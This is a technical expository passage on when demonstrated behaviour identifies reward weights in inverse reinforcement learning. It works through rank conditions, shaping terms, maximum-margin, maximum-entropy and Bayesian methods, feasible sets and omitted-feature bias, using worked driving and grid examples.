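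This version of the condition does not depend on the observed policy, so a researcher who knows the setting can test a list of features before collecting any demonstrations. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests the features by comparing matrix ranks. One matrix holds the value of each feature for every state and action, and another holds the shaping terms, with one column for each state. If the rank of the two matrices side by side equals the sum of their separate ranks, no nonzero reward can be built both from the features and from the shaping terms, and the reward is unique. If the features are also linearly independent, the weights are unique too.

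In Rust's 1987 study of bus engines, observed choices fix the feature weights. A maintenance manager repeatedly decides whether to keep a bus's engine or replace it. In a simplified version, the running-cost feature is −x for keeping an engine with mileage x and 0 for replacing it, and the replacement feature is −1 for replacing and 0 for keeping. Suppose some combination of the two, with weights v = (v₁, v₂), were a shaping term. Replacing an engine gives −v₂ and leads to the same new engine at any mileage, so h would have to be the same at every mileage. The shaping term would then be one constant for both actions. Keeping an engine gives −v₁x, which is constant only if v₁ = 0. The constant is then 0, so v₂ is also 0 and there is no null direction.

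Some software runs a rank check automatically. EconIRL, a package for estimating such models, prints "Design rank: 2/2" before it fits two features to 9,410 observations of 90 buses. The buses reached only 52 of the 90 mileage levels in the model. The missing levels need not matter, because two different mileages can supply the two independent equations needed to find two weights.

The test becomes stricter if the demonstrator must obey a limit. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two options worth 0 and 2. A softmax demonstrator would choose the better option 88% of the time, but a rule caps that share at 75%. The choices then fit any reward difference of at least log 3 ≈ 1.1, and a researcher who overlooked the rule would report 1.1 instead of 2. The reward can be recovered in such cases only if the features cannot reproduce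 the cost that the rule limits, or any mixture of that cost with a shaping term.

### Progress, weather and constant sums

Engineers often reward a robot for getting closer to its goal. For a walker with a discount factor of 0.9, a progress feature can be the current distance from home minus 0.9 times the distance after the next move. If the walker is 10 steps from home, a step forward scores 10 − 0.9 × 9 = 1.9 and standing still scores 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, so the feature distinguishes the two actions.

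The weight on the feature h(s) − γE[h(s′)], where h is the distance from home, cannot be found from observed walks. The feature is a shaping term, so its expected discounted total depends only on where the walker starts. If γ = 0.9 and the walker starts at distance 10, standing still forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and going straight home also collects 10. Weights of 0 and 100 therefore predict the same walk.

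The failure occurs only when the 0.9 in the feature matches the walker's discount factor. If progress is instead defined as the current distance minus the next distance, a walker who stands still forever collects 0 and one who goes straight home collects about 6.5, so the weight is identifiable. When the walker's discount factor is close to 1, the two definitions are nearly the same, and the weight is identifiable in principle but hard to estimate.

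The walker example also shows that a common check for identifiability is not sufficient. EconIRL's *Reward Projection and Feature Rank* recommends checking the rank of the immediate feature differences, f(s,a) − f(s,a₀), where a₀ is a reference action. It describes this check as sufficient but not necessary, because actions can also differ in the states they lead to. The walker's progress feature passes the check, with an immediate difference of 0.9, but its weight is still not identifiable.

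The proof on that page is correct, but it starts from reward differences that the researcher has already recovered. Recovering them usually requires an anchor action, whose reward the researcher assumes is known in every state. The shortcut is safe with an anchor because a change of weights must leave the anchor's reward unchanged, so h(s) = γE[h(s′)] whenever the demonstrator takes that action. Since γ is below 1, h must be zero everywhere, and no shaping term remains. Without an anchor, the researcher has to check the long-run differences in R.

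Weather poses a different problem because the driver cannot affect it. Suppose a feature equals 1 whenever it rains, and that rain and dry weather each have an 80% chance of lasting to the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected discounted total of rainy steps is about 6.1 for a driver who sets out in rain and about 3.9 for one who sets out in dry weather. No action changes either total, so the difference in R between any two actions is zero, and the driver will drive the same way whether they hate rain or love it.

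The weight becomes identifiable if the feature involves something the driver controls. A driver who slows down in the rain gives evidence about the weight on speed in wet weather, but not about the weight on rain itself. Someone who can choose to stay indoors has some control over getting wet, so their choices can reveal how much they mind it.

Features that always add up to the same number cause a milder failure. Abbeel and Ng's grid had 64 blocks with one feature per block, and since every square lies in exactly one block, the features always sum to 1. Adding the same number to all 64 weights adds a constant to the reward, which is a shaping term. With a softmax demonstrator, a researcher could therefore learn the differences between the block weights but not the weights themselves. Features for the left, middle and right lanes of a motorway have the same problem. Leaving out one lane's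 feature fixes it, and the other two weights then measure preferences relative to that lane.

### Features that depend only on the state

Many features describe the demonstrator's state rather than its action. EconIRL points out that the immediate differences between actions are zero for such features, because they take the same value for every action. These features can still affect choices when actions lead to different states. For example, overtaking the lorry raises the expected count of the feature "being on open road" from 0 to 9.

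Cao and colleagues work out when choices determine a reward that depends only on the state. The demonstrator has no influence over a function of the state if, in every state, its expected value at the next step is the same for every action. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the only such functions are constants. A weaker condition can be enough for a researcher who uses a short list of state features, because only shaping terms built from those features matter.

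The condition is simpler when each action has one certain outcome. Two states are linked if the demonstrator can reach either of them in one step from the same starting state, or if a chain of such links joins them. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. The mouse on the chequered floor fails this test because squares link only to squares of the same colour.

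When outcomes are uncertain, linked states are not enough. A demonstrator with only one action may have a chance of reaching every state from every other, which links them all, but its behavior reveals nothing about the reward because it makes no choices. Cao and colleagues show that the result still holds if each state has as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states.

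One advantage of assuming a state-only reward is that the observed choices can contradict it. If two actions lead to the same future, a softmax demonstrator with a state-only reward takes them equally often, so a driver who regularly prefers one must care about the action itself. More generally, Cao and colleagues count m equations for each state and only one unknown, so most policies are not consistent with any state-only reward.

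### Six features and three numbers

In control engineering, the features are often squares and products of the state and the action. For a driver who keeps correcting the car's position, the state s is the distance from the centre of the lane and the action a is the steering correction. The next position is a weighted sum of s and a, plus normally distributed noise. Cao and colleagues analyse this kind of problem with a reward made from six features: s², sa, a², s, a and the constant 1.

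The softmax policy is then a normal distribution over corrections, with mean k₁s + k₂ and the same spread at every position. Even unlimited observation of the driver gives only three numbers, the slope k₁, the intercept k₂ and the spread, so it can't determine six weights. The other three degrees of freedom come from the shaping terms. If h is a quadratic function of s, then h(s) − γE[h(s′)] is a weighted sum of the same six features. A quadratic has three coefficients, so there are three independent null directions, even though the six features are linearly independent.

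Now suppose the researcher uses only s² and a², which penalize being off-centre and steering hard, and that the next position is s + a plus noise. Any h that contains s² produces a shaping term that contains the product sa, which these two features can't reproduce. An h without s² produces no squares. Therefore, no combination of the two features is a shaping term, and both weights are identifiable. The driver and the road are the same as before, but the researcher has assumed that the weights on sa and three other features are zero.

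### Demonstrators with a deadline

So far the demonstrator's process has had no end. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, study softmax demonstrators who act for a known number of steps T and whose reward stays the same throughout. Each step then gives its own set of equations:

log π_t(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V_{t+1}(s′)] − V_t(s)

The unknowns are the reward r, which is common to all steps, and the values V_t, which are not. Since nothing follows the last step, V_T is zero. Both sets of unknowns enter linearly, so a computer can find every solution. Any two rewards that produce the same policy differ by a member of a subspace K, which contains each change d that can be written as

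d(s,a) = u_t(s) − γE[u_{t+1}(s′)]

at every step t, with u_T = 0. The change d must be a shaping term at all steps at once. On the last step this reduces to d(s,a) = u_{T−1}(s), so the change must be the same for every action in any state that the demonstrator can occupy at that time.

If K contains only constants, the model is strongly identifiable in Kim and colleagues' sense. Shehab and colleagues emphasise that a computer can check this in polynomial time. For a 5-by-5 grid with four moves and a horizon of 15, the full table has 1,500 rows and 475 columns. Cao and colleagues' condition for deadlines uses a row for every sequence of actions, which would mean hundreds of millions of rows for the same grid.

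Shehab and colleagues ran the test on three versions of this grid. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the demonstrator moves at random to a neighbouring square or stays where it is. On the open grid, the reward was identifiable up to a constant from any starting square, but not after they removed the chance of staying still, as expected from the mouse example. In the second version, the demonstrator started inside a strip of squares that it could leave but not re-enter. In the third, a wall allowed only upward movement along the left-hand column, and the demonstrator started at the bottom. Both of these versions failed the test, and the undetermined rewards were those in the strip and along the wall.

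Features restrict the reward further because it must be a weighted sum of them, so the only changes that matter are the members of K that the features can produce. Shehab and colleagues returned to the grid with the wall and placed two landmarks on it, a burger joint and a charging station. Each feature was the negative of the number of horizontal and vertical steps to one landmark. The model had not been strongly identifiable without features, but they report that it was with these features in all four placements they tried. Both features depend only on the state, so a check of immediate differences between actions would have ruled them out.

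The paper contradicts itself about one of the four placements, labeled (a). In the other three, the features and K share only the zero reward, so the choices determine the reward exactly. For (a), the paper reports that the features and K share the constant rewards, but it then states that the features can't produce a constant in any of the four placements and concludes that the true reward is exactly recoverable in all of them.

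If the two landmarks are in opposite corners of a 5-by-5 grid, the distances to them add up to 8 from every square, so a weighted sum of the features can be constant. No other placement of two separate landmarks has this property. If the reported overlap for (a) is right, the landmarks must be in opposite corners, and the claim of exact recovery is wrong for that case.

The reward is then identifiable up to a constant, but only the difference between the two weights is identifiable. Adding 1 to both weights lowers the reward by 8 on every square, which doesn't change the demonstrator's behavior. For example, someone with weights (1, 0) wants to be near the burger joint and is indifferent to the charging station, while someone with weights (0, −1) is indifferent to burgers and wants to be far from the charging station. Both behave the same way, because every step towards one corner of this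 grid is a step away from the other. Strong identifiability of the reward is therefore not enough to interpret the weights as preferences.

A deadline helps with some of the earlier failures. On the last step, the walker's progress feature still differs by 0.9 between moving and standing still, and no later steps offset that difference, so the walker's final choices determine the weight. The deadline does not help with proportional features or the weather.

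### Uniqueness by assumption

Shorter lists of features pass these tests more easily. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends restricting the reward to chosen features partly because "the smaller the set of features, the easier to identify the reward". This is mathematically correct, since removing a feature can't create a null direction.

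The objection to removing a feature is that it assumes the feature's weight is zero. With both lorry features on the list, infinitely many pairs of weights fit. A researcher who lists only the act of overtaking gets a unique weight of 0.8, and one who lists only the open road gets a unique weight of 0.8/9 ≈ 0.09. Both models pass the rank test and reproduce the 69% exactly, but the first implies that the driver likes overtaking itself and the second that the driver overtakes to reach the open road. If the driver is really Driver A, who dislikes overtaking and values the open road at 0.2, both models are wrong. Rawat and Rust therefore treat a known form for the reward as an identifying assumption, like an anchor action.

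One response is to infer the features from behaviour as well. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) poses the problem of finding a table of features and a set of weights that together reproduce a given policy, where the weights may change over time. This removes the need to pick features by hand but makes the weights harder to interpret. Any set of features can be replaced by independent mixtures of those features, with the weights adjusted to give the same reward, so individual weights mean little until someone chooses which mixtures to use.

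Observed choices can reveal that the feature list is wrong when there are many more log-odds than weights. A wrong list then often fails to fit, as the overtaking model would if the hard overtake had log-odds of 1.5. But the fit stays perfect if the listed features can reproduce the missing one up to a shaping term. Overtaking and open road can each replace the other in this way, so observing the same choice more times would not show that one of them is missing.

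## Demonstrators who always act best, and rules for choosing among weights

The driver in the overtaking example chose among three options in fixed proportions, which gave the researcher an equation for the weights. A driver who always takes the best option would choose the hard overtake every time, so the researcher would learn only that no other option is better. That gives inequalities instead of equations.

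### A cone of weights

An optimal demonstrator's policy is worth at least as much as any alternative policy π. Since value is the weights times the feature counts, this means

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) for every π

where μ_E holds the demonstrator's feature counts. If w satisfies all these inequalities, so does any positive multiple of w, and so does the sum of any two solutions. The solutions therefore form a cone with its tip at zero. Zero is always a solution, because zero weights make every policy equally good. If v is a null direction, v·μ_E equals v·μ(π) for every policy, so the cone contains the whole line through v. The rank condition is therefore still necessary, but it no longer guarantees a unique answer.

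Suppose the driver picks the hard overtake, with a speed gain of 2 and a discomfort of 4, from the original menu. This choice beats both other options only if

w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0

On a rougher stretch of road, the only overtake available has a speed gain of 1 and a discomfort of 3, and the driver stays in lane. This gives

w₁ + 3w₂ ≤ 0

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives w₂ ≤ 0, so the two choices rule out a driver who enjoys discomfort. The speed weight must also be between 2 and 3 times the size of the discomfort weight, unless both are zero. The pairs (2.1, −1), (2.9, −1) and (29, −10) all fit, but a driver with weights (2.1, −1) would refuse an overtake with a speed gain of 2 and a discomfort of 5, while one with (2.9, −1) would take it.

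An overtake with a new ratio of discomfort to speed narrows the interval, because the driver's choice shows which side of that ratio the weights lie on. A researcher who can choose which overtakes to offer could halve the interval each time.

A continuous range of options can reveal the exact ratio of the weights. If the driver can pick any speed gain x, with a discomfort of x², the best choice is x = w₁/(−2w₂). If the driver picks 1.25, then w₁/(−w₂) is exactly 2.5. The scale of the weights remains unknown, because an optimal demonstrator has no noise level to measure it against.

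Two choices that contradict earlier ones can also rule out all weights except zero. If the driver once stays in lane when offered the first menu, and once accepts the rough overtake, both inequalities must also hold in reverse. Then w₁ + 2w₂ = 0 and w₁ + 3w₂ = 0, so both weights are zero.

### Why noise can help

Suppose a softmax driver with weights (5, −2) faces the same two menus. The proportions in the first menu give w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. In the second, the driver takes the rough overtake 27% of the time, so its log-odds are −1 and w₁ + 3w₂ = −1. The only solution is (5, −2). The choices of an optimal driver with the same weights would have shown only that w₁/|w₂| is between 2 and 3.

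The difference comes from how many distinct policies the researcher could observe. An optimal demonstrator usually takes one fixed action in each state, as Rawat and Rust note, so with n states and m actions in each there are only mⁿ such policies. The possible weights vary continuously, so most policies that are optimal for some weights are optimal for a whole region of them. A softmax demonstrator's probabilities change whenever the weights change, except along null directions. They show which option is better and by how much.

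A moderate amount of noise in the driver's choices helps the researcher most. To estimate the second menu's log-odds with a standard error of 10%, the researcher needs about 510 observations of the driver with weights (5, −2). If the weights were ten times larger, the driver would almost never make a mistake, and the researcher would need about 22,000 observations, with one mistake expected among them. If the weights were ten times smaller, the choices would be close to coin flips, and the researcher would need about 40,000 observations.

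The extra information depends on the assumption that people make mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose a little. Suppose instead that the driver takes the best option 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise. This driver makes mistakes equally often for every ratio strictly between 2 and 3, so the frequency of mistakes doesn't narrow down the weights any further.

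### Maximum margin and matched feature counts

A researcher has to add a rule to get a single answer from a cone. The maximum margin rule, which goes back to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, picks the weights that make the demonstrator's behaviour score higher than the alternatives by the largest possible margin. Multiplying the weights by ten multiplies every margin by ten, so the rule also needs a limit on the size of the weights, such as a length of at most 1.

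In the overtaking example, the chosen option beats its closest rival by w₁ + 2w₂ in the first menu and by −(w₁ + 3w₂) in the second. Maximizing the smaller margin makes the two equal, which gives a ratio of 2.5, midway between the bounds of 2 and 3. If the refused overtake had a speed gain of 2 and a discomfort of 6 instead of 1 and 3, refusing it would give the same inequality and the same interval, but the second margin would double and the rule would return a ratio of 2.67. The rule assumes that the driver's choices were clear-cut, but those choices are also consistent with a ratio of 2.05, which would make the first choice nearly a tie.

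The size limit also sets the weights' component along any null direction to zero, because moving along one uses up length without widening any margin. An optimal driver who overtakes the lorry gives the single inequality w₁ + 9w₂ ≥ 0, where w₁ is the weight on the act of overtaking and w₂ the weight on each step of open road. The rule returns weights proportional to (1, 9), so the open road accounts for 99% of the value of overtaking. If the researcher measures open road in units of ten steps, the same demonstration has an open-road feature count of 0.9 instead of 9, the weights become proportional to (1, 0.9), and the open road's share of the value falls to 45%.

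Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) developed a version that learns costs from example routes or policies in *Maximum Margin Planning*. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) describes it as requiring the teacher's behaviour to cost less than every alternative by a margin scaled by a loss. The loss measures how much an alternative differs from the teacher's behaviour, so a nearly identical route can have nearly the same cost. The researcher chooses the loss, and a different loss can lead to different weights.

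Abbeel and Ng used margins for another purpose, to match the demonstrator's feature counts. Their algorithm keeps a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. At each step it finds the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, and adds the best policy for those weights to the list. It stops when the widest margin is no more than ε. Some mixture of the listed policies then has feature counts within ε of the demonstrator's.

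The stopping rule shows why matching feature counts doesn't identify the weights. The algorithm stops when no weights clearly favour the demonstrator over the policies it has found. With the optimal driver and the original menu, if the algorithm starts from the policy of always keeping lane, the weights with the widest margin are proportional to (1, 2). These describe a driver who enjoys discomfort even more than speed. The best policy for these weights is to take the hard overtake every time, which matches the driver exactly, so the algorithm stops even though the sign of the discomfort weight may well be wrong.

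### Maximum entropy

Different policies can also have the same feature counts. A driver who always overtakes mildly has an average speed gain of 1 and an average discomfort of 2. So does one who flips a coin between keeping lane and overtaking hard. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the distribution of behaviour that matches the counts and is otherwise as spread out as possible, as measured by entropy. Here, that means choosing each of the three options a third of the time. They argued that any other distribution would show preferences that the feature counts do not imply.

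When outcomes are random, the method needs causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that ordinary entropy also includes the randomness of the transitions, so maximising it could favour a policy for leading to states where transitions are unpredictable. Maximising causal entropy instead gives the softmax demonstrator.

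The weights come from maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices. With a noise level of 1, the log-probability of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), or

w·f(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

Count the choice made after t steps γᵗ times as much as the first one, and average over the demonstrator's runs. The V terms cancel from one step to the next, leaving only the one for the starting state:

L(w) = w·μ_E − V(s₀)

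To find the slope of L, differentiate V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)) with respect to the weights. The result is the average, over the actions the model would take, of f(s,a) + γE[∇V(s′)]. This is the recursion that defines feature counts, so the derivative of V(s₀) is μ(w), the feature counts of a softmax demonstrator with weights w. Therefore

∇L(w) = μ_E − μ(w)

If the model's runs contain less of a feature than the demonstrator's do, raising that feature's weight raises the likelihood. At the maximum, the model's feature counts match the demonstrator's. Ziebart and colleagues derived the same gradient, without discounting, for a distribution over whole paths.

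If v is a null direction, v·f is a shaping term, so v·μ is the same for every policy from a given start. Hence v·∇L(w) = v·μ_E − v·μ(w) = 0 for every w, and the likelihood is constant along v. If w maximises the likelihood, so does w plus any multiple of v.

Maximum entropy resolves only the ambiguity about which policy to choose, although people often present it as a cure for the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. Ziebart and colleagues call recovering the exact weights an ill-posed problem and use the entropy principle to choose a distribution. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which covers very large populations of interacting agents, also describes the method as selecting one policy among those that match the expert's feature statistics. By contrast, the Primer describes it as choosing "the reward function" whose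 policy has maximal causal entropy, but infinitely many reward functions have that policy when there is a null direction.

Software still has to return some weights, and their position along a null direction depends on where the search started. Take the softmax driver from the original menu, whose proportions imply w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. Every option's features are a multiple of (1, 2), so the gap in feature counts is also a multiple of (1, 2), and ordinary gradient ascent moves only in that direction. Starting at (0, 0), it ends at (0.2, 0.4). Starting at (3, −1), it stays there. Both results fit the data perfectly, but the weights reached from the conventional starting point of zero describe a driver who enjoys discomfort. The smoother overtake, with a speed gain of 1 and a discomfort of 1, has a 65% chance under those weights and an 88% chance under (3, −1).

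Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 12 weeks of GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They described each route by 22 features: the miles in each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. On 7,403 trips not used for fitting, the most likely route shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route. Maximum margin planning achieved 75.3%, and predicting the fastest route achieved 72.4%.

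This test measures how well the method predicts routes, and it cannot detect errors along null directions. The road features have such a direction if every stretch of road has exactly one road type and one speed category, because adding 1 to every road-type weight and subtracting 1 from every speed weight leaves every route's reward unchanged. In its review of travel models, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) also distinguishes between matching observed routes and recovering preferences.

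### Priors over the weights

A Bayesian researcher reports a range of weights, each with a probability. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine a prior, which describes what the researcher believes before seeing the demonstrations, with the likelihood of the demonstrator's actions:

p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) p(w)

The result, called the posterior, is wide where the data leave the weights uncertain, which is an advantage over rules that return a single answer.

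Null directions limit what the posterior can add. Write the weights as w = u + cv, where v is a null direction, c is the position along it, and u is the rest. The likelihood depends only on u, so

p(c | u, data) = p(data | u) p(c, u) / [p(data | u) p(u)] = p(c | u)

For any given u, the posterior along the null direction is the same as the prior. A million more demonstrations would not change it.

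For the softmax driver, suppose the weights are independent and normal under the researcher's prior, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Unlimited data from the original menu establish that w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. The posterior mean is then (0.2, 0.4), and the position along the null direction keeps its prior standard deviation of 1. The posterior probability that the driver enjoys discomfort is 81%, up from 50%. With this prior, both features get credit for the hard overtakes, and discomfort gets more because its values are larger. A researcher who believes that nobody enjoys discomfort can put that in the prior and get a more plausible answer, but the sign of the discomfort weight then comes from that belief rather than the driver's choices.

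A uniform prior does not settle the choice among weights, because the probabilities it gives depend on which quantity it is uniform over. For the optimal driver, the ratio of the speed weight to the discomfort weight lies between 2 and 3. A uniform prior on this ratio gives a 50% chance that it is below 2.5, while a uniform prior on the inverse ratio, discomfort to speed, gives a 60% chance of the same outcome.

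Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, found a related problem in a common prior for settings with a separate reward for each state and action. This prior makes all rewards between −1 and 1 equally likely, and they prove that it can make some policies more probable than others before anyone has observed the demonstrator. For the same setting, they replace it with a prior that limits the long-run values instead of the rewards and makes all policies equally likely. For softmax demonstrators, this applies to all policies whose action probabilities stay above a chosen minimum.

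To plan in a new setting, they then average all the rewards that fit the demonstrator. For a softmax demonstrator who can reach every state, the average is the log-policy, log π(a|s), after rescaling. For an optimal demonstrator, it is 1 for the action taken in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. In both cases, the average rewards repeating what the demonstrator did.

Lazzati and Metelli see the same tendency in their simulations. In one, a demonstrator crosses a grid using arrow actions, and the policy is then planned for a new grid that reverses the arrows, so that "left" moves right. The policy still tends to repeat the demonstrated actions, as the log-policy did in the roadworks example, whereas someone trying to reach a particular square would reverse them. They offer the method for cases where no further data or assumptions are available. The average is a defensible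 compromise in those cases, but it doesn't recover the demonstrator's purpose.

### Few features and few changes

Another rule is to prefer simple rewards. A common version, an L1 penalty, picks the weights whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which tends to set some of them to zero. Ziebart and colleagues' fitting procedure for the taxi data had a similar effect. For the softmax driver, where w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, the smallest sum is at (0, 0.5). These weights describe a driver who doesn't care about speed and overtakes because they like the discomfort. If the real weights are (3, −1), the driver actually likes speed and dislikes discomfort, so the rule is wrong about both features.

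Simplicity can be more useful when the reward changes over time. If each step can have its own reward, a softmax demonstrator's choices resolve none of the shaping ambiguity, even with a deadline. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay assume that the reward changes only a few times. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each period for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the policy, and then starts a new period. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time.

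They tested the algorithm on a 5-by-5 grid over 50 steps, during which the demonstrator's rewards changed five times at random. Given the exact policy, or 8 million recorded runs, it found all five changes. It found an average of 3.5 with 1 million runs and 1.1 with 200,000. The algorithm chooses the simplest explanation that fits the data within estimation error, so with less data it merges periods in which the demonstrator had different rewards. Few field studies of people could supply millions of runs.

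One method infers the features as well as the weights by assuming that only a few features are needed. It puts the rewards in a table with one column per step, and the rank of this table is the number of features needed. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so the method minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values, which is much easier to compute with. On a grid where the demonstrator's interest in a home square and a water square varied over time, the method recovered both features. Other features could reproduce the same rewards, so the recovered features had to be aligned with the true ones before the two could be compared.

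The low-rank reward also worked well on grids with new barriers or with squares that were hard to leave. In the grid with barriers, its average log-likelihood for new behaviour was −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 for a maximum entropy method. The maximum entropy method had the true features but had to use the same reward at every step, which explains part of its disadvantage. The experiment shows that assuming few features works when the assumption is true, as it was by design on this grid.

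### Keeping the whole set

A researcher can also keep every reward that fits, known as the feasible set, and try to shrink it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this with several demonstrators who all make mistakes. The researcher states how far, at most, each demonstrator's behaviour could fall short of the best possible. This loosens the inequalities so that one mistake doesn't collapse the cone. If the overtaking driver may lose up to 0.2 in each menu, and the discomfort weight is fixed at −1, the speed weight lies between 1.9 and 3.2.

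The method keeps only the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's inequalities. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and Kim and colleagues give a test for when it shrinks it. They also prove that a group of demonstrators can rule out all seriously wrong rewards even if none of them is close to optimal, as long as their experience covers enough of the setting. Methods that maximise likelihood can fail in this case because they tend to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did often, including their shared mistakes.

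Kim and colleagues' main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten the trip to a goal. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal. They evaluated the truly optimal behaviour under the recovered reward and measured how far it fell short of the best possible value. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a maximum entropy method. They saw a similar pattern when they trained a small language model on demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools.

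A reward can leave only a small shortfall and still be wrong. A constant reward would bring the shortfall to zero and satisfy every demonstrator's inequalities, so no number of demonstrators can rule it out. Kim and colleagues exclude it by choosing the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy, which they assume is much worse. The researcher therefore has to supply the baseline as well as the limits on the demonstrators' mistakes. Where the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them.

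The choice can also depend on what the researcher wants to know. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the answer that minimises the largest possible error over all rewards in the feasible set. When the answer is a reward, it may lie outside the set, just as the centre of a ring does not lie on the ring.

In Lazzati and Metelli's example, Alice attaches unknown values to passing a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road, so the reward has three weights. The researcher has six pieces of evidence, including a demonstration and several comparisons, and wants to know how much more Alice values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The weights that fit the evidence give differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the researcher cannot tell which policy Alice prefers. Their method gives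 the midpoint, 0.20, with a largest possible error of 0.82. An arbitrary choice among the weights that fit could have been off by up to 1.64, and the researcher would have had no warning of this.

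## Missing features and mistaken models of the person

The rank test and the rules for choosing among weights assume that the listed features can express the demonstrator's reward, and that the researcher knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into choices. With people, both assumptions are usually false to some degree. Fitting software returns weights even when these assumptions fail, often with small standard errors.

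### The fitted weights as a projection

For a softmax demonstrator with a noise level of 1, let b hold the observed log-odds, each minus its correction for later noise, and let D again be the table of differences in long-run feature counts. If the list of features is complete, b = Dw. Now suppose that the researcher has left out one feature with weight u, and let z hold the differences in its long-run counts. The choices then follow

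b = Dw + uz

while the researcher looks for a θ that satisfies b = Dθ. There may be no exact solution. The researcher can then minimise the weighted squared error (b − Dθ)ᵀW(b − Dθ), where the matrix W sets how much each equation counts. Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ = (DᵀWD)⁻¹DᵀWb

as long as the inverse exists. EconIRL derives the same formula for reward differences and describes the result as a projection, meaning the closest match that the chosen features can express under that weighting. Substituting the true b shows where the missing weight goes:

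θ = w + ug, with g = (DᵀWD)⁻¹DᵀWz

The vector g holds the coefficients that best reproduce the missing feature from the listed ones. Each listed feature's estimated weight includes a share of the missing feature's weight, in proportion to its coefficient in g.

A motorway driver has a weight of 3 on speed, −1 on discomfort and −2 on closeness to other cars, but the researcher lists only speed and discomfort. In the recorded traffic, closeness always equals half the discomfort, while speed varies separately. The coefficients in g are then 0 for speed and ½ for discomfort, so the fitted weights are 3 on speed and −1 + (−2)(½) = −2 on discomfort. The fit is perfect, because an overtake with speed gain s and discomfort d has a true reward of 3s − d − 2(d/2) = 3s − 2d. The two listed features also pass the rank test, and more data of the same kind would only make the researcher more confident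 that the weight on discomfort is −2.

Now suppose the driver can overtake when no other cars are near, with a speed gain of 1 and a discomfort of 2. The true log-odds of overtaking rather than keeping lane are 3 − 2 = 1, so the driver overtakes 73% of the time. The fitted weights give 3 − 4 = −1, or 27%. The fitted discomfort weight of −2 correctly summarises how the driver responds to discomfort in heavy traffic, where discomfort and closeness to other cars occur together, but it overstates how much the driver dislikes discomfort itself.

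The projection also depends on which situations the researcher records. Suppose a share p of the choices comes from the busy motorway and the rest from empty roads, with the same mix of speeds and discomforts on both. If every choice counts equally, the fitted discomfort weight is −1 − p. For a driver whose preferences never change, the weight is −2 if all the choices are recorded on the motorway, −1 if all are recorded on empty roads, and −1.5 if they are split evenly.

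When there are two options and the misfit is small, maximum likelihood acts roughly like least squares with each situation weighted by its frequency times π(1 − π), where π is the chance of taking the first option. Situations in which the driver nearly always makes the same choice therefore count for little. EconIRL warns that a projection can be accurate for common choices and still fail in a forecast that relies on rare ones.

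### Omissions that look like noise

On the busy motorway, we can't tell from the choices that the closeness feature has been left out, because the discomfort feature reproduces it exactly, just as either lorry feature could replace the other.

The result changes if closeness varies independently of speed and discomfort. Suppose half the overtakes bring the car one unit closer to other traffic than staying in lane would, and the other half take it one unit farther away. With a speed gain of 1 and a discomfort of 2, the driver accepts 27% of the overtakes that go closer and 95% of those that go farther away, or 61% overall. With a discomfort of 3, the driver accepts 12% and 88%, or 50% overall.

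A researcher who recorded the other cars could split the data and notice the gap. Without that record, the researcher would see only the overall shares, which the weights (1.35, −0.45) fit exactly. The ratio of these weights is correct, but both are less than half their true size, so the driver appears to have the same tastes but to choose much less consistently. A third kind of overtake, with a discomfort of 1, would provide a hint, because the fitted weights predict 71% acceptance and the driver accepts 74%. Detecting that difference at three standard errors takes about 2,000 observations.

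In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use this apparent noise as a warning sign. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm down so that it carries a cup close to the table, but the robot's features don't include distance from the table. An ordinary Bayesian method would spread probability over the available weights, but this doesn't help because the method assumes that some choice of those weights is right.

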